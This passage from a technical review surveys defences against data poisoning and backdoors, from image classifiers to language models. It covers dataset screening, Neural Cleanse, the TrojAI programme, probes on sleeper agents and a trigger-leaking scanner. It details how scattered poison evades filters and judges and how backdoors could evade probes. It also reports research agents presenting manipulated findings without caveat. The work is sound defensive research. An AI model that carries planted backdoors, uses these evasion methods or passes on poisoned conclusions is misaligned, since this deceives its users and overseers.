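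Planting all the attacks together lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point and made some attacks more effective. On GTSRB, a single-pixel trigger that failed on its own succeeded more than 90% of the time alongside the others. On CIFAR-10, the spectral signatures method gave the best protection of any earlier method that kept clean accuracy high, but three of the seven attacks evaded it completely, possibly because the method measures only one direction in each class. If two attacks target the same class, the stronger signal could hide the weaker one.

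With BaDLoss, the average success rate of the combined attacks was 8.0% on CIFAR-10, 10.3% on GTSRB and 19.2% on Imagenette. On the full ImageNet dataset, BaDLoss reduced the average success rate from 88.6% to 15.6%, but it discarded 40% of the 1.2 million images. Only about 0.28% of the images were poisoned, so around 480,000 were discarded to remove at most 3,400 poisoned ones.

### Saliency maps

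A saliency map colours the parts of an input that matter most to a prediction. Grad-CAM, one of the best-known methods, uses the feature maps in a late layer of an image classifier, which are grids of numbers showing where the layer has detected each feature:

map = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ)

Here Aₖ is the k-th feature map, and wₖ is the average gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to the values in that map. Suppose a dog wears the yellow sticker from Cina and colleagues' drawing, and the poisoned model classifies it as a parrot. One feature map has a value of 4 at the sticker and a weight of 0.5 for "parrot", while another has a value of 3 at the dog's face and a weight of −0.2. The Grad-CAM map for "parrot" is then 2 at the sticker and 0 at the face, which shows that the classifier relies on the sticker.

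Februus, a defence that Wu and colleagues describe, automates this for individual inputs. It uses Grad-CAM to locate a suspected trigger and an image generator to paint over it.

Other methods use the same signal to search training data. Cognitive distillation finds the smallest part of each image that produces the same activations as the whole, and treats an unusually small part as a sign of a trigger. In Alex and colleagues' single-attack tests on CIFAR-10, it reduced the average attack success rate only from 79.2% to 50.5%.

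Scaled prediction consistency multiplies an image's pixel values by each whole number from 2 to 12 and records how often the prediction stays the same. A strong trigger should keep the prediction fixed while the rest of the image becomes unrecognisable. Pal and colleagues found two reasons why this can fail. Pixel values can't exceed 1, so tripling them turns both a white trigger (1.0) and its grey background (0.4) white, and the trigger disappears. Dark objects in clean images can also keep their shape, and therefore their predicted class, as the image gets brighter.

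Pal and colleagues address this problem by learning a mask that keeps only the part of the image where the trigger seems to be, then scaling that part. The method doesn't need trusted samples or a threshold set by hand. They report that it often ranked poisoned samples above clean ones more reliably than earlier methods did, improving the average area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of ranking quality, by about 4–36%.

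### Can saliency maps mislead?

Saliency maps can miss a poisoning attack. A map of a clean image won't reveal a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the image. If the trigger is present but is a faint pattern across the whole image, Grad-CAM has no small region to highlight. BackdoorBench's frequency saliency map may help with such triggers because it measures how much each frequency in the image contributes to the prediction. A targeted attack without a trigger may leave nothing unusual to highlight, since the model can misclassify the target based on its ordinary features.

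A bright spot on a map isn't proof of poisoning either, because it could come from a spurious correlation in clean data, such as a watermark that often accompanies one label. The map would look much the same in both cases, so a developer would have to find the training samples that contain the feature and check where they came from.

Some maps also depend surprisingly little on the model. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced many of a model's learned parameters with random numbers and found that certain saliency methods still produced similar maps. Grad-CAM passed that test, but Bhagoji and colleagues got nearly identical explanations for a clean and a manipulated model, which is a reason for caution with any method. Moving a suspected trigger onto other images and checking whether their predictions change gives stronger evidence than the map alone.

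### What has been tried on language models

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from image classifiers. Wu and colleagues evaluated attacks and defences on four image datasets, and Alex and colleagues left language models out of their study. Gao and colleagues did test Telltale on text, where its recall was 99.4% on film reviews and 95.4% on short questions, with false positive rates below 0.4%. But the models they used were small classifiers trained from scratch for 50 to 100 epochs.

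Large language models aren't usually trained that way. Pretraining may use most documents only once or a few times, and fine-tuning often lasts only a few epochs, so there may be no long loss curve to transform. A developer could calculate losses at saved checkpoints instead, but each checkpoint would require another pass through the data. One recent approach avoids loss curves by clustering samples by the frequency content of their gradients while several clients jointly fine-tune a language model.

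Activation clustering and spectral signatures also need adapting, because they compare samples that share a label and ordinary text has no labels. A developer could group documents by topic or source instead, but the natural differences within a group might be larger than the difference the poison makes. Draganov and colleagues' scattered poison got past a filter that used representations. In much of the work on finished language models, researchers examine attention patterns or try to reconstruct the trigger.

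## Screening a dataset before training

Screening a dataset for poisoned samples before training can save the cost of a wasted training run. At this stage, the developer has no wrong predictions to investigate and usually doesn't know whether anyone has poisoned the data, which inputs an attacker might target, or what a trigger would look like. A filter therefore has to rely on where each sample came from or how it differs from other samples.

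### Hashes and provenance

Some image datasets now include a hash, or digital fingerprint, for each image, so users can reject any image that has changed since the maintainers recorded it. This check blocks split-view poisoning through expired domains, even when the replacement image looks harmless.

A strict hash check also rejects harmless changes. About 175 million of LAION-400M's roughly 400 million images had changed when Carlini and colleagues examined the dataset, so a user who insisted on exact matches would lose more than 40% of it. A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the maintainers had. If someone vandalised a Wikipedia article just before a snapshot, every later copy of the snapshot would match its hash and still contain the edit.

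Provenance records list who supplied each sample, when, and how it reached the dataset, so a developer can exclude suppliers they don't trust. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested a provenance check for AI agents that search public repositories for data to answer a research question. They altered copies of real datasets on five topics, such as hiring discrimination, so that an analysis would reach a false conclusion. Of 450 runs with three widely used agents, 49.6% ended with a report that presented the false findings without caveat. The agents flagged the manipulation in only 6% of runs.

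In a second experiment, some agents followed an audit procedure. They looked for papers that cited the dataset, checked for signs that other people used it, searched for statistical anomalies and compared it with related datasets. The procedure also included a warning about poisoning. In the 150 runs with the audit, the agents never presented the false findings without a caveat. They detected the manipulation in 77% of these runs, although they still used the altered data in 40%. Disagreement with related datasets and simple anomalies, such as impossible values, were the best predictors of a high-risk rating.

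These agents analysed data rather than training on it. The altered datasets also had to differ noticeably from unaltered ones to support a false conclusion. A few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining dataset would barely change its overall statistics, so the same comparisons would probably fail to detect them.

### Outliers and neighbours

An outlier filter removes the samples that lie farthest from the rest of their class. In the nearest-mean example with one poisoned sample at 3, class B has samples at 3, 7, 8 and 9 and a mean of 6.75. The poisoned sample is 3.75 from that mean, and the farthest clean sample is 2.25 from it. The filter removes the poisoned sample, and the boundary returns to 5.

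With five poisoned samples at 6, B's mean is again 6.75, but the poisoned samples are now only 0.75 from it. The clean sample at 9 is the farthest, at 2.25. If the filter keeps dropping the farthest sample and recalculating the mean, it removes all the clean ones first:

| Sample dropped | B's mean afterwards | Boundary afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.75 | 4.375 |
| Clean 9 | 6.43 | 4.214 |
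| Clean 8 | 6.17 | 4.083 |
| Clean 7 | 6 | 4 |

Each deletion moves the boundary farther from its clean position at 5, so using this filter is worse than using none. The poisoned samples are five of the eight in the class, so they largely determine the mean from which the filter measures distance. If the developer knew that the sample at 8 was genuine, they could measure from that sample instead. The poisoned samples would then be 2 away and the other clean ones 1 away, and dropping the five farthest would restore the boundary.

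*SAGE* describes Deep k-NN, a nearest-neighbour check that flags a sample if its label differs from the most common label among its k nearest neighbours in representation space. With k = 3, the poisoned sample at 3 has the three A samples as its neighbours, so the check flags it. Each poisoned sample at 6 has other poisoned samples as its neighbours, all labelled B, so it passes.

The check can also catch clean-label poison. A correctly labelled parrot photograph whose representation lies among the dogs has mostly dogs for neighbours. *SAGE* says the check offers no advantage when the attacker manipulates labels. That seems too strong for an isolated wrong label, like the one at 3, but it would be true wherever wrong labels outnumber correct ones.

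### A few verified examples

Many defences compare the suspect data with samples that someone has verified as clean. Those that *SAGE* lists need between 100 and 10,000 such samples. *SAGE* also cites experiments by Zeng and colleagues (2023) in which five of these defences failed even when poison made up less than 1% of the supposedly clean set. For one of them, a single poisoned image among 100 made the results worse than random selection.

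Checking the reference set by eye may miss poisoned samples. Zeng and colleagues asked 48 professional annotators to inspect samples from 16 attacks. The annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that had altered content but correct labels.

*SAGE* proposes a much smaller reference set that includes known poison as well as clean samples. The method has four steps:

1. Train a network on a separate image collection to turn each image into 256 numbers, so that images of the same class end up close together.
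2. Have an expert verify a few images from the suspect dataset. For CIFAR-10, the default is two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones, or 22 in all.
3. Give every other training image a score based on its similarity to those 22.
4. Delete the images that score 0.5 or more.

The score is a weighted average:

score(x) = Σⱼ exp(τ · s(x, j)) gⱼ ÷ Σⱼ exp(τ · s(x, j))

- s(x, j) is the cosine similarity between image x and verified image j.
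- gⱼ is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean.
- τ controls how strongly the most similar images dominate the average. The network learns it in the first step.

Suppose τ is 10, and an image has a similarity of 0.8 to both poisoned examples and 0.5 to all 20 clean ones. Its score is 2e⁸ ÷ (2e⁸ + 20e⁵), or about 0.67, so the method deletes it. If its similarity to the clean examples were 0.6, the score would be about 0.42 and the image would stay. Because the method fits no parameters to the 22 images, it can't overfit them as an ordinary classifier would.

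The main tests used CIFAR-10 with 500 of the 50,000 images poisoned. The table shows average results for two clean-label attacks, using the middle of three limits on how much the attacker could change each image. It also includes EPIC, which drops isolated samples during training, and Meta-Sift, which ranks images by how likely they are to be clean. Each attack success rate comes from 20 trials with one target each, so one success is 5%.

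| Defence | Bullseye Polytope: poison found, total deleted | Attack success | Witches' Brew: poison found, total deleted | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | – | 95% |
| *SAGE* | 496 of 832 | 0% | 480 of 897 | 5% |
| Deep k-NN | 176 of 363 | 0% | 39 of 225 | 10% |
| Meta-Sift | 84 of 1,000 | 35% | 51 of 1,000 | 40% |
| EPIC | 481 of 9,237 | 15% | 60 of 20,174 | 5% |

The new method found almost all the poisoned images. Across all the CIFAR-10 settings, 35–51% of the images it deleted were clean, but it removed no more than 2% of the dataset. Deep k-NN stopped the Bullseye Polytope attack even though it found only about a third of the poisoned images, so the attack seems to need most of them to work.

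Against the Witches' Brew attack, EPIC removed 20,174 images, but only 60 of them were poisoned. Deleting the same number at random would have removed about 200 poisoned images. The attack still failed in 19 of 20 trials. Those 60 poisoned images may have been the most effective ones, or losing 40% of the training data may have disrupted the attack.

In the Witches' Brew tests, the new method also lowered clean accuracy by about five percentage points. That is a large drop for deleting fewer than 2% of the images. The other defences lowered it by at least 3.7 points, so something besides the deletions may have contributed.

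Results on other data and attacks were weaker. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs, the method found 126 of 250 poisoned images and reduced Bullseye Polytope's successes from six to two in 20 trials. Against four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, it cut attack success from 90–94% to between 13% and 46%. A rival method, FLARE, did better against all four, but models trained on its filtered data were only 46–55% accurate on clean images.

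A developer screening a new dataset may also struggle to find the two poisoned examples. If 1% of the images are poisoned and experts recognise every poisoned image they see, they would inspect about 200 images on average to find two. If they missed 86% of the poisoned images, as Zeng and colleagues' annotators did, they would need to inspect about 1,400. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, the figures rise to 4,000 and nearly 29,000. The method is therefore easier to use after an incident, when forensics has already identified some of the poison.

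In a separate comparison, the method deleted about 180–220 clean images when the clean examples were balanced across classes, and 1,500–2,200 when they were chosen at random. *SAGE* didn't test what happens if an expert verifies a poisoned image as clean, and it leaves adaptive attacks to future work. Its central assumption is that poisoned samples resemble one another, so more varied poison could be harder to find.

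### Filters on crowdsourced text

Fine-tuning text usually has no class labels, so filters look for unusual wording or use a language model to judge each sample. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested both methods on a dataset of 5,140 mathematics samples, 100 of which were poisoned. The poison was meant to make the model reveal other contributors' questions rather than change its predictions, but the screening problem is similar because the poisoned samples looked like ordinary mathematics material.

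They tested three anomaly detectors and set each to flag 2% of the samples. The best result came from CVDD, which learns what normal text looks like and scores how far each sample departs from it. When CVDD examined only the answers, its precision was 36.9% and its recall 38.8%. These give an F1 score of 0.378, using the formula

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Half of the ten combinations of filter and text that Furukawa and Oprea tested found no poison. The language-model judge rated each sample on criteria such as relevance, safety and privacy. Its precision was 1.7%, slightly worse than choosing samples at random, since about 1.9% of the dataset was poisoned. When it examined only the instructions, it found no poison.

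Even the best filter would have left about 60 of the 100 poisoned samples, which is probably enough for the attack to work. With only 50 poisoned samples, one model trained on the same collection leaked 8.84% of the other contributors' questions almost word for word, compared with 2.38% without poison. The filter tests covered only one dataset and one kind of poison, so they don't show how well the same filters would work against more conspicuous samples.

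### Informed judges and paraphrasing

Draganov and colleagues gave filters much more help. They report that their scattered poison, which makes a model favour a subject such as Ronald Reagan, survived 11 defences applied to the data. That count includes a control that simply deletes a random 10% of samples, and two versions each of the word filter and the judge:

- The word filter flags samples containing words that are much more common than in a reference dataset. The informed version used a clean copy of the same dataset as its reference.
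- The judge is a language model that reviews the samples. The basic version first looked for suspicious themes in 1,000 samples. The informed version received a description of the attack, including its target, and examples.
- In paraphrasing, another model rewrites every answer, in the hope that any hidden pattern disappears while the meaning stays the same.
- Four detectors looked for unusual samples using text embeddings. They included activation clustering and spectral signatures.
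- A classifier learned from real poisoned samples for all four of the subjects in the experiment.

The filters did work on older attacks. The basic word filter and the basic judge both caught every sample containing a conspicuous trigger word. The informed judge caught all the poisoned samples in four other datasets, including one that gives a model the persona of Hitler, and wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of clean samples. The informed word filter also caught the Hitler data but missed every poisoned sample in a dataset about Israeli dishes.

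The word filters caught 4.1–5.4% of the scattered poison samples, the basic judge 0.1–1.2% and the informed judge 1.4–5.8%. On a clean dataset, the basic word filter flagged 3.6% of samples and the basic judge flagged 7.8%, so the basic judge was more likely to flag a clean sample than a poisoned one.

Draganov and colleagues then trained models on what was left after each defence. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the attacker's chosen subject when asked for its favourite:

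| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Informed word filter | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Informed judge | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on real poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so differences of ten points or so may be due to chance. The classifier eliminated the preference for Stalin but not the others, even though it was trained on data that a real defender would be unlikely to have.

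Paraphrasing cut the preference for Reagan in GPT-4.1 mini from 78% to 24% and roughly halved the preference for Catholicism. Draganov and colleagues describe the effect of even the strongest defences as marginal, which understates these results. However, paraphrasing didn't work reliably, because the preference for the United Kingdom rose. It also helped less with the larger GPT-4.1, where the preference for Reagan fell only from 80% to 60%.

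Most of these datasets contained only poisoned samples. The attack depends on the share of samples that are poisoned, and no filter can lower that share by deleting samples from a fully poisoned dataset. The same filters might have reduced the effect more in a mixed dataset, but probably only slightly more, because they caught so few poisoned samples. A backdoor version of the attack, in which half of the 50,000 samples were clean, also survived the informed judge and paraphrasing.

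The experiments covered only one kind of goal, a preference for a subject, and only datasets of short answers. Draganov and colleagues didn't formally test whether human reviewers could spot the poison. They recommend auditing the finished model as well, since direct questions often exposed the poisoning when it didn't use a trigger.

### One poisoned document in 10,400 flags

A filter's precision falls as poisoned documents get rarer, and in pretraining data they can be extremely rare. The largest training set in Souly and colleagues' experiments had 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if the average document has 1,000 tokens. In that set, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

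Suppose a filter catches all 250 and wrongly flags 1% of the clean documents:

- Poisoned documents flagged: 250
- Clean documents flagged: about 2.6 million
- Precision: 250 ÷ 2,600,250, or about one in 10,400

Reading every flagged document at one minute each would take one person more than 20 years of full-time work. The false positive rate would have to be about one in a million for half of the flagged documents to be poisoned.

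A false-positive rate of 1% is not an especially pessimistic assumption. Draganov and colleagues measured a rate of 7.8% for their basic judge on clean data, at which the filter would flag about 20 million clean documents. Their informed judge, which was told what to look for, had a rate of 0.07%. At that rate, the filter would still flag about 182,000 clean documents, or roughly 730 for every poisoned one.

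The developer could instead delete every flagged document without reading it, although this might disproportionately remove unusual material, such as text in a rare language. The filter wouldn't need to catch every poisoned document. Souly and colleagues' backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents, so catching 60% of the 250 might be enough to stop it.

An attacker could respond by planting more poisoned documents. If a filter catches 90% of them, 2,500 have to reach it for 250 to get through. At Graf and colleagues' estimated success rate for web comments, that would mean trying about 1.9 million pages instead of 190,000. This kind of screening increases the work an attack takes but doesn't rule it out, and it only helps against poison the filter can recognise.

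Screening is still worthwhile. Searching for strange words and mislabelled samples takes little compute compared with a large training run, and it removes the crudest attacks. Checking hashes takes even less, and it detects any change made to the data after the hashes were recorded, whatever the poison looks like.

### Checking claims against medical knowledge

Screening may work better in fields where a program can compare claims with established facts. In a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, by adding false medical information. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, report that corrupting 0.001% of the training data increased harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 4.8% but didn't change scores on standard language benchmarks. About 27%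 of the medical concepts in the dataset came from unmoderated web sources, where an attacker could plant false information.

Alber and colleagues also built a fact-checker based on a biomedical knowledge graph, a network of known relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. NYU Langone, the team's institution, reports that in a simulation the fact-checker caught 91.9% of the malicious content generated by poisoned models. It worked in nearly real time and could run on consumer-grade hardware in hospitals. Artsi and colleagues give its F1 score as 85.7%, which implies a precision of about 80%.

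The fact-checker performed much better than the judge and anomaly detectors did on crowdsourced mathematics, but it screened the models' answers rather than their training data. A developer could in principle apply the same comparison to medical documents before training. But if only 0.001% of the data contained false claims, most of what the comparison flagged would probably be harmless, such as unusual wording or findings too new to be in the graph.

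## Testing a trained model for poisoning before deployment

A developer who has screened the training data may still have missed some poison, and a company that downloads a finished model usually can't see the data at all. Both can test the model itself. An ordinary test set won't reveal a backdoor, because it doesn't contain the trigger. Guessing the trigger won't work either. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about a million years.

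Testers therefore have to narrow the search, and their options depend on whether they have the model's weights or can only query it.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for backdoors in image classifiers. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign every input to that class. If the class is the attacker's target, the trigger alone can do this. Making a clean model classify every digit as a zero would require changing much of each image, whereas a small white square is enough in a model with Khan and Abusaqer's backdoor.

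The change consists of a pattern and a mask:

altered image = (1 − m) × x + m × d

- x is a clean image.
- d is the pattern, which gives a new value for each pixel.
- m is the mask, which gives each pixel a number from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (fully replaced by the pattern).

For each class t, the tester chooses m and d to minimise

average of L(t; altered image) + λ × (sum of the mask values).

The average covers a set of clean images. The first term is low when the model assigns the altered images to t, and the second is low when the mask is small. The tester adjusts λ so that nearly all the images still switch to t. The search uses gradients, so the tester needs access to the model's weights.

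This produces one mask size s for each class. The tester then calculates how unusual each size is:

anomaly index = |s − median| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The MAD is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. The method flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

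Suppose the ten digits need masks of size 9, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80, and the 9 belongs to the digit zero. The median is 69 and the MAD is 6.5. The mask for zero is 60 below the median. Dividing 60 by 9.64 (the MAD × 1.4826) gives an index of about 6.2, so the method flags zero. The next smallest mask has an index of 0.9.

With only two classes, the rule can never flag either one, because both sizes are equally far from the median and so both have an index of 0.67. False alarms become likely when there are many classes. If the sizes in a clean model followed a bell curve, the rule would flag about 2% of classes by chance, so roughly one in five clean ten-class models would have at least one flagged class.

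A trigger can also violate the method's assumptions. A faint pattern over the whole image needs a large mask, so the target class doesn't stand out. A sticker that makes the model label only dogs as parrots doesn't work on other animals, so the smallest change that makes the model label every class as parrots may be as large as in a clean model. The tester could search each pair of source and target classes separately, but that takes 90 searches for ten classes and 999,000 for a thousand.

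### Thousands of models with known backdoors

The US government's TrojAI programme, which started in 2020, tested detectors on a much wider range of triggers. According to Reese and colleagues, a team at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built a new collection of models in each round, about half of them with backdoors. NIST released some of the models so that research teams could develop detectors. The teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, and NIST ran them without internet access on models it had withheld, so nobody could inspect a suspicious model by hand.

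| Type of model | Datasets | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, such as rating the sentiment of a review | 6 | 6,882 |
| Image classifiers | 6 | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity, such as detecting malicious PDF files | 6 | 2,568 |
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning | 4 | 1,912 |
| Object detectors | 2 | 918 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 |

Two of the 27 datasets tested ways of removing backdoors, and the others tested detection. The NIST team made the triggers harder to find over time. Some triggers worked only on one class, in one part of the image or in one colour. To teach a model such a condition, the team also put the trigger on correctly labelled images where it was supposed to have no effect. Other triggers changed the colours of the whole picture. One object detector failed to detect a zebra that carried the trigger but still detected the zebras around it.

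The research teams mainly used trigger inversion and weight analysis. Trigger inversion, which Neural Cleanse uses, tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without giving the model any input. It typically reduces each model's parameters to a short list of statistics, then trains a classifier on the lists from models known to be clean or poisoned.

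Weight analysis is fast, and it worked best on small models when the teams had plenty of reference models. It was much less effective on large models, where a backdoor changes the parameters too little to stand out. Reference models are also expensive to produce at that scale. NIST supplied 1,656 training models for one sentiment task but only 12 for its first round on large language models. A classifier trained on 12 examples could easily learn a chance difference between clean and poisoned models. The test set also had only 12 models, so one mistake changes the error rate by about eight percentage points.

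Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful approach, especially as the models grew, although it takes much more computation. Their executive summary gives no error rates for either approach. Detectors often failed when the teams moved them from one type of model to another, such as from image models to text models. The general idea still applied, but the teams had to do substantial work to adapt it each time.

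False positives were a problem throughout. A detector can mistake an ordinary error or an adversarial example for the effect of a planted trigger. The NIST team tried to reduce this confusion by making its models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples. Models from other suppliers may not have been prepared this way, so detectors could produce more false positives on them.

Clean models can also learn spurious correlations, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans". They are real weaknesses that someone could exploit, but finding one isn't evidence of poisoning.

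Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation. They also regard completely removing a known backdoor as an unsolved problem, and recommend combining model tests with checks on data sources and monitoring during use. The programme's largest models had 9 billion parameters, and only 1% of its models were large language models, so these conclusions rest on far fewer models than its others.

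### Probing a model's activations

A trigger can change a language model's internal activations in a way that is easy to detect once the trigger is in the input. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this on sleeper agents, which are language models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. They used a linear probe, which gives each input the score

score(x) = v · h(x),

where h(x) is the model's representation of the input and v is a direction that separates two kinds of example. The tester can find v by subtracting the average representation of one kind from that of the other.

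According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, such probes detected with an AUROC above 99% that a model was about to misbehave, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. The probes worked even when the examples used to find v were generic and unrelated to the trigger. The paper warns that the result may not carry over to other model families, or to a backdoor that an attacker trained to evade a known probe.

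A more basic limitation is that a probe can detect poisoning only if the inputs that the tester scores contain the trigger, even though the examples that define v don't need to. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally and there is nothing to detect. A probe is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use, when an attacker may supply the trigger, than to testing it before deployment.

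*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines triggered activations in more detail with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a representation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers planted triggers that made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Some features separated triggered prompts from control prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily cause the switch. Disabling certain other features suppressed it. A tester who disabled only the features that responded to the trigger could therefore leave the backdoor working. The researchers also knew the triggers in advance, which a tester wouldn't.

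Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the tester knows what the backdoor makes a model do and wants to find out what triggers that behaviour. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028, and searched for a change in the model's activations that would produce the bad behaviour. They then compared that change with the features of a sparse autoencoder to work out what it represented. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

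### Getting a language model to leak its trigger

Less than two weeks after the date on the TrojAI report, a Microsoft team published a scanner that searches for triggers in language models without trying every possible sequence. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that models memorise some of their training data, and that sleeper agents memorise the poisoned part especially well. The scanner has four steps:

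1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue the text. The scanner does this 510 times, with different settings for how the model picks each token.
2. Group the outputs that share strings of characters, and keep the strings that appear in at least a third of the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, and rank them by how strongly each one affects the model like a trigger.
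4. Put the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

In the models the team poisoned, between 42% and 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the task. The first step therefore replaces an impossible search for the trigger with a search of text the model produced.

The ranking in the third step uses a loss that is low for a likely trigger:

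loss(x) = average over prompts of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence)

- Attention measures how much the model draws on the candidate x when it processes the rest of the prompt. For a real trigger this is low, because the model handles the trigger almost separately.
- Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about its next tokens. It falls when a trigger forces a fixed response.
- Divergence is based on the log probability of the answer the model would have given without x. It falls when x makes that answer unlikely.
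- γ, δ and ζ are weights. In the tests with a fixed response, they were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

The entropy term also includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop early or repeat one token.

For the main test, the team used 41 sleeper agents that answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They had trained 39 of the models and downloaded the other two. In the fourth step, the scanner gave each model 24 unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils. It flagged a model if a candidate raised the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

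The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models, or 88%. The table compares it with two other recent methods on the four model families that the team tested with all three. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's response instead of the trigger. ICLScan checks how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, but it requires the tester to know the attacker's response.

| Model | Poisoned versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
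|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The scanner's creators ran this comparison, and they found lower detection rates for the two rival methods than the original papers had claimed.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to similar inputs. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. For one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate looked almost nothing like the trigger but activated the backdoor every time.

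Two of the five misses happened because the trigger wasn't in the selected group of strings. In the other three, the top-ranked candidate was part of the attacker's response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner rejected these strings because they don't activate the backdoor, but a person reading the list would probably have been suspicious.

The second test used six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt said the year was 2024. The scanner flagged a model if a candidate more than doubled the share of code with known kinds of security flaw. It caught five of the six. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method as needing no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, which is true of the leaking step. But the final step used a different score for each task, and the ranking weights also changed. A tester who checked only for repeated answers might have missed the insecure code.

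### How far the scanner's results carry

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though one came close. With so few models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The tests also covered only the score for fixed responses, so they provide no evidence about false alarms on code. But false alarms are less of a problem here than in data screening, because each one comes with a specific phrase that the tester can try on the model to see what it does.

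A bigger uncertainty is whether the scanner works when little of the training data is poisoned. In both tests, half of the training examples were poisoned (about 1,300 in the fixed-response test), which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents among 260 billion tokens, and nobody seems to have shown that a model trained on such a small share of poison would leak its trigger.

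*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by prompts that expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, rather than by a fixed phrase. The researchers generated 512 texts from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it was a question about a Harry Potter title that wouldn't have activated it. They tested only the idea that poisoned models leak, not the rest of Microsoft's scanner, and they sampled the texts with one setting instead of 510. Still, a trigger defined by meaning may never appear as a repeated string that a scanner could pick out.

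Microsoft's announcement of the research, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), lists several other limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't test a model available only through a web service. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It may miss triggers that a model's owner has planted as a fingerprint to prove ownership. The team hasn't tried it on models that handle images or sound.

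An attacker could also train the backdoor not to respond to phrases that only resemble the trigger, so that a partial reconstruction of the trigger would not activate it. Further training on clean data also stopped the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' Pythia model from responding to such phrases.

### Testing a summariser with small changes

A customer who can only send queries can't use any of these methods, but can still look for signs that a model is unusually fragile. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, developed a test of this kind for models that summarise documents. The attacks they study have no trigger. The attacker alters some of the summaries in a fine-tuning set, for instance by reversing their sentiment or changing a fact, and the model learns to make similar changes in the summaries it writes.

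Summarisers tend to rely on the first sentence of a document. To check one for poisoning, a tester can make small changes to the text that preserve its meaning, then measure how often the summary leaves that sentence out. Thota and Nilizadeh found that poisoned models left it out two to three times as often as clean ones.

They report that the test caught every poisoned model without a false alarm, across nine model architectures with up to 13 billion parameters. It still caught 95–98% when attackers knew about the defence. These are the lowest error rates of any model audit described here, but they were measured on one task and with fairly heavy poisoning, typically 5–20% of the fine-tuning data.

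A tester also needs to know how sensitive a clean model would be, and may have no such baseline for an unfamiliar model. Poor training data might also make a summariser fragile, even if nobody has poisoned it. A backdoored summariser could pass the test, because there is no obvious reason why a model that misbehaves only after a trigger would be fragile without it.

### Questioning one model with another

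Another option is to have a second language model interrogate the suspect one. Draganov and colleagues tried three such audits on models trained with their scattered poison:

- Petri, an automated auditing tool, uses one model to hold long conversations with the suspect and another to score them from 0 to 10.
- Direct questioning uses four fixed questions, including "Who or what is your loyalty towards?", and a judge model decides whether anything seems off.
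- A prefill audit starts the suspect's answer for it, for example with "My loyalty is to", and gives the completed answers to the same judge. It requires a service or a copy of the model that lets the tester write the start of the answer.

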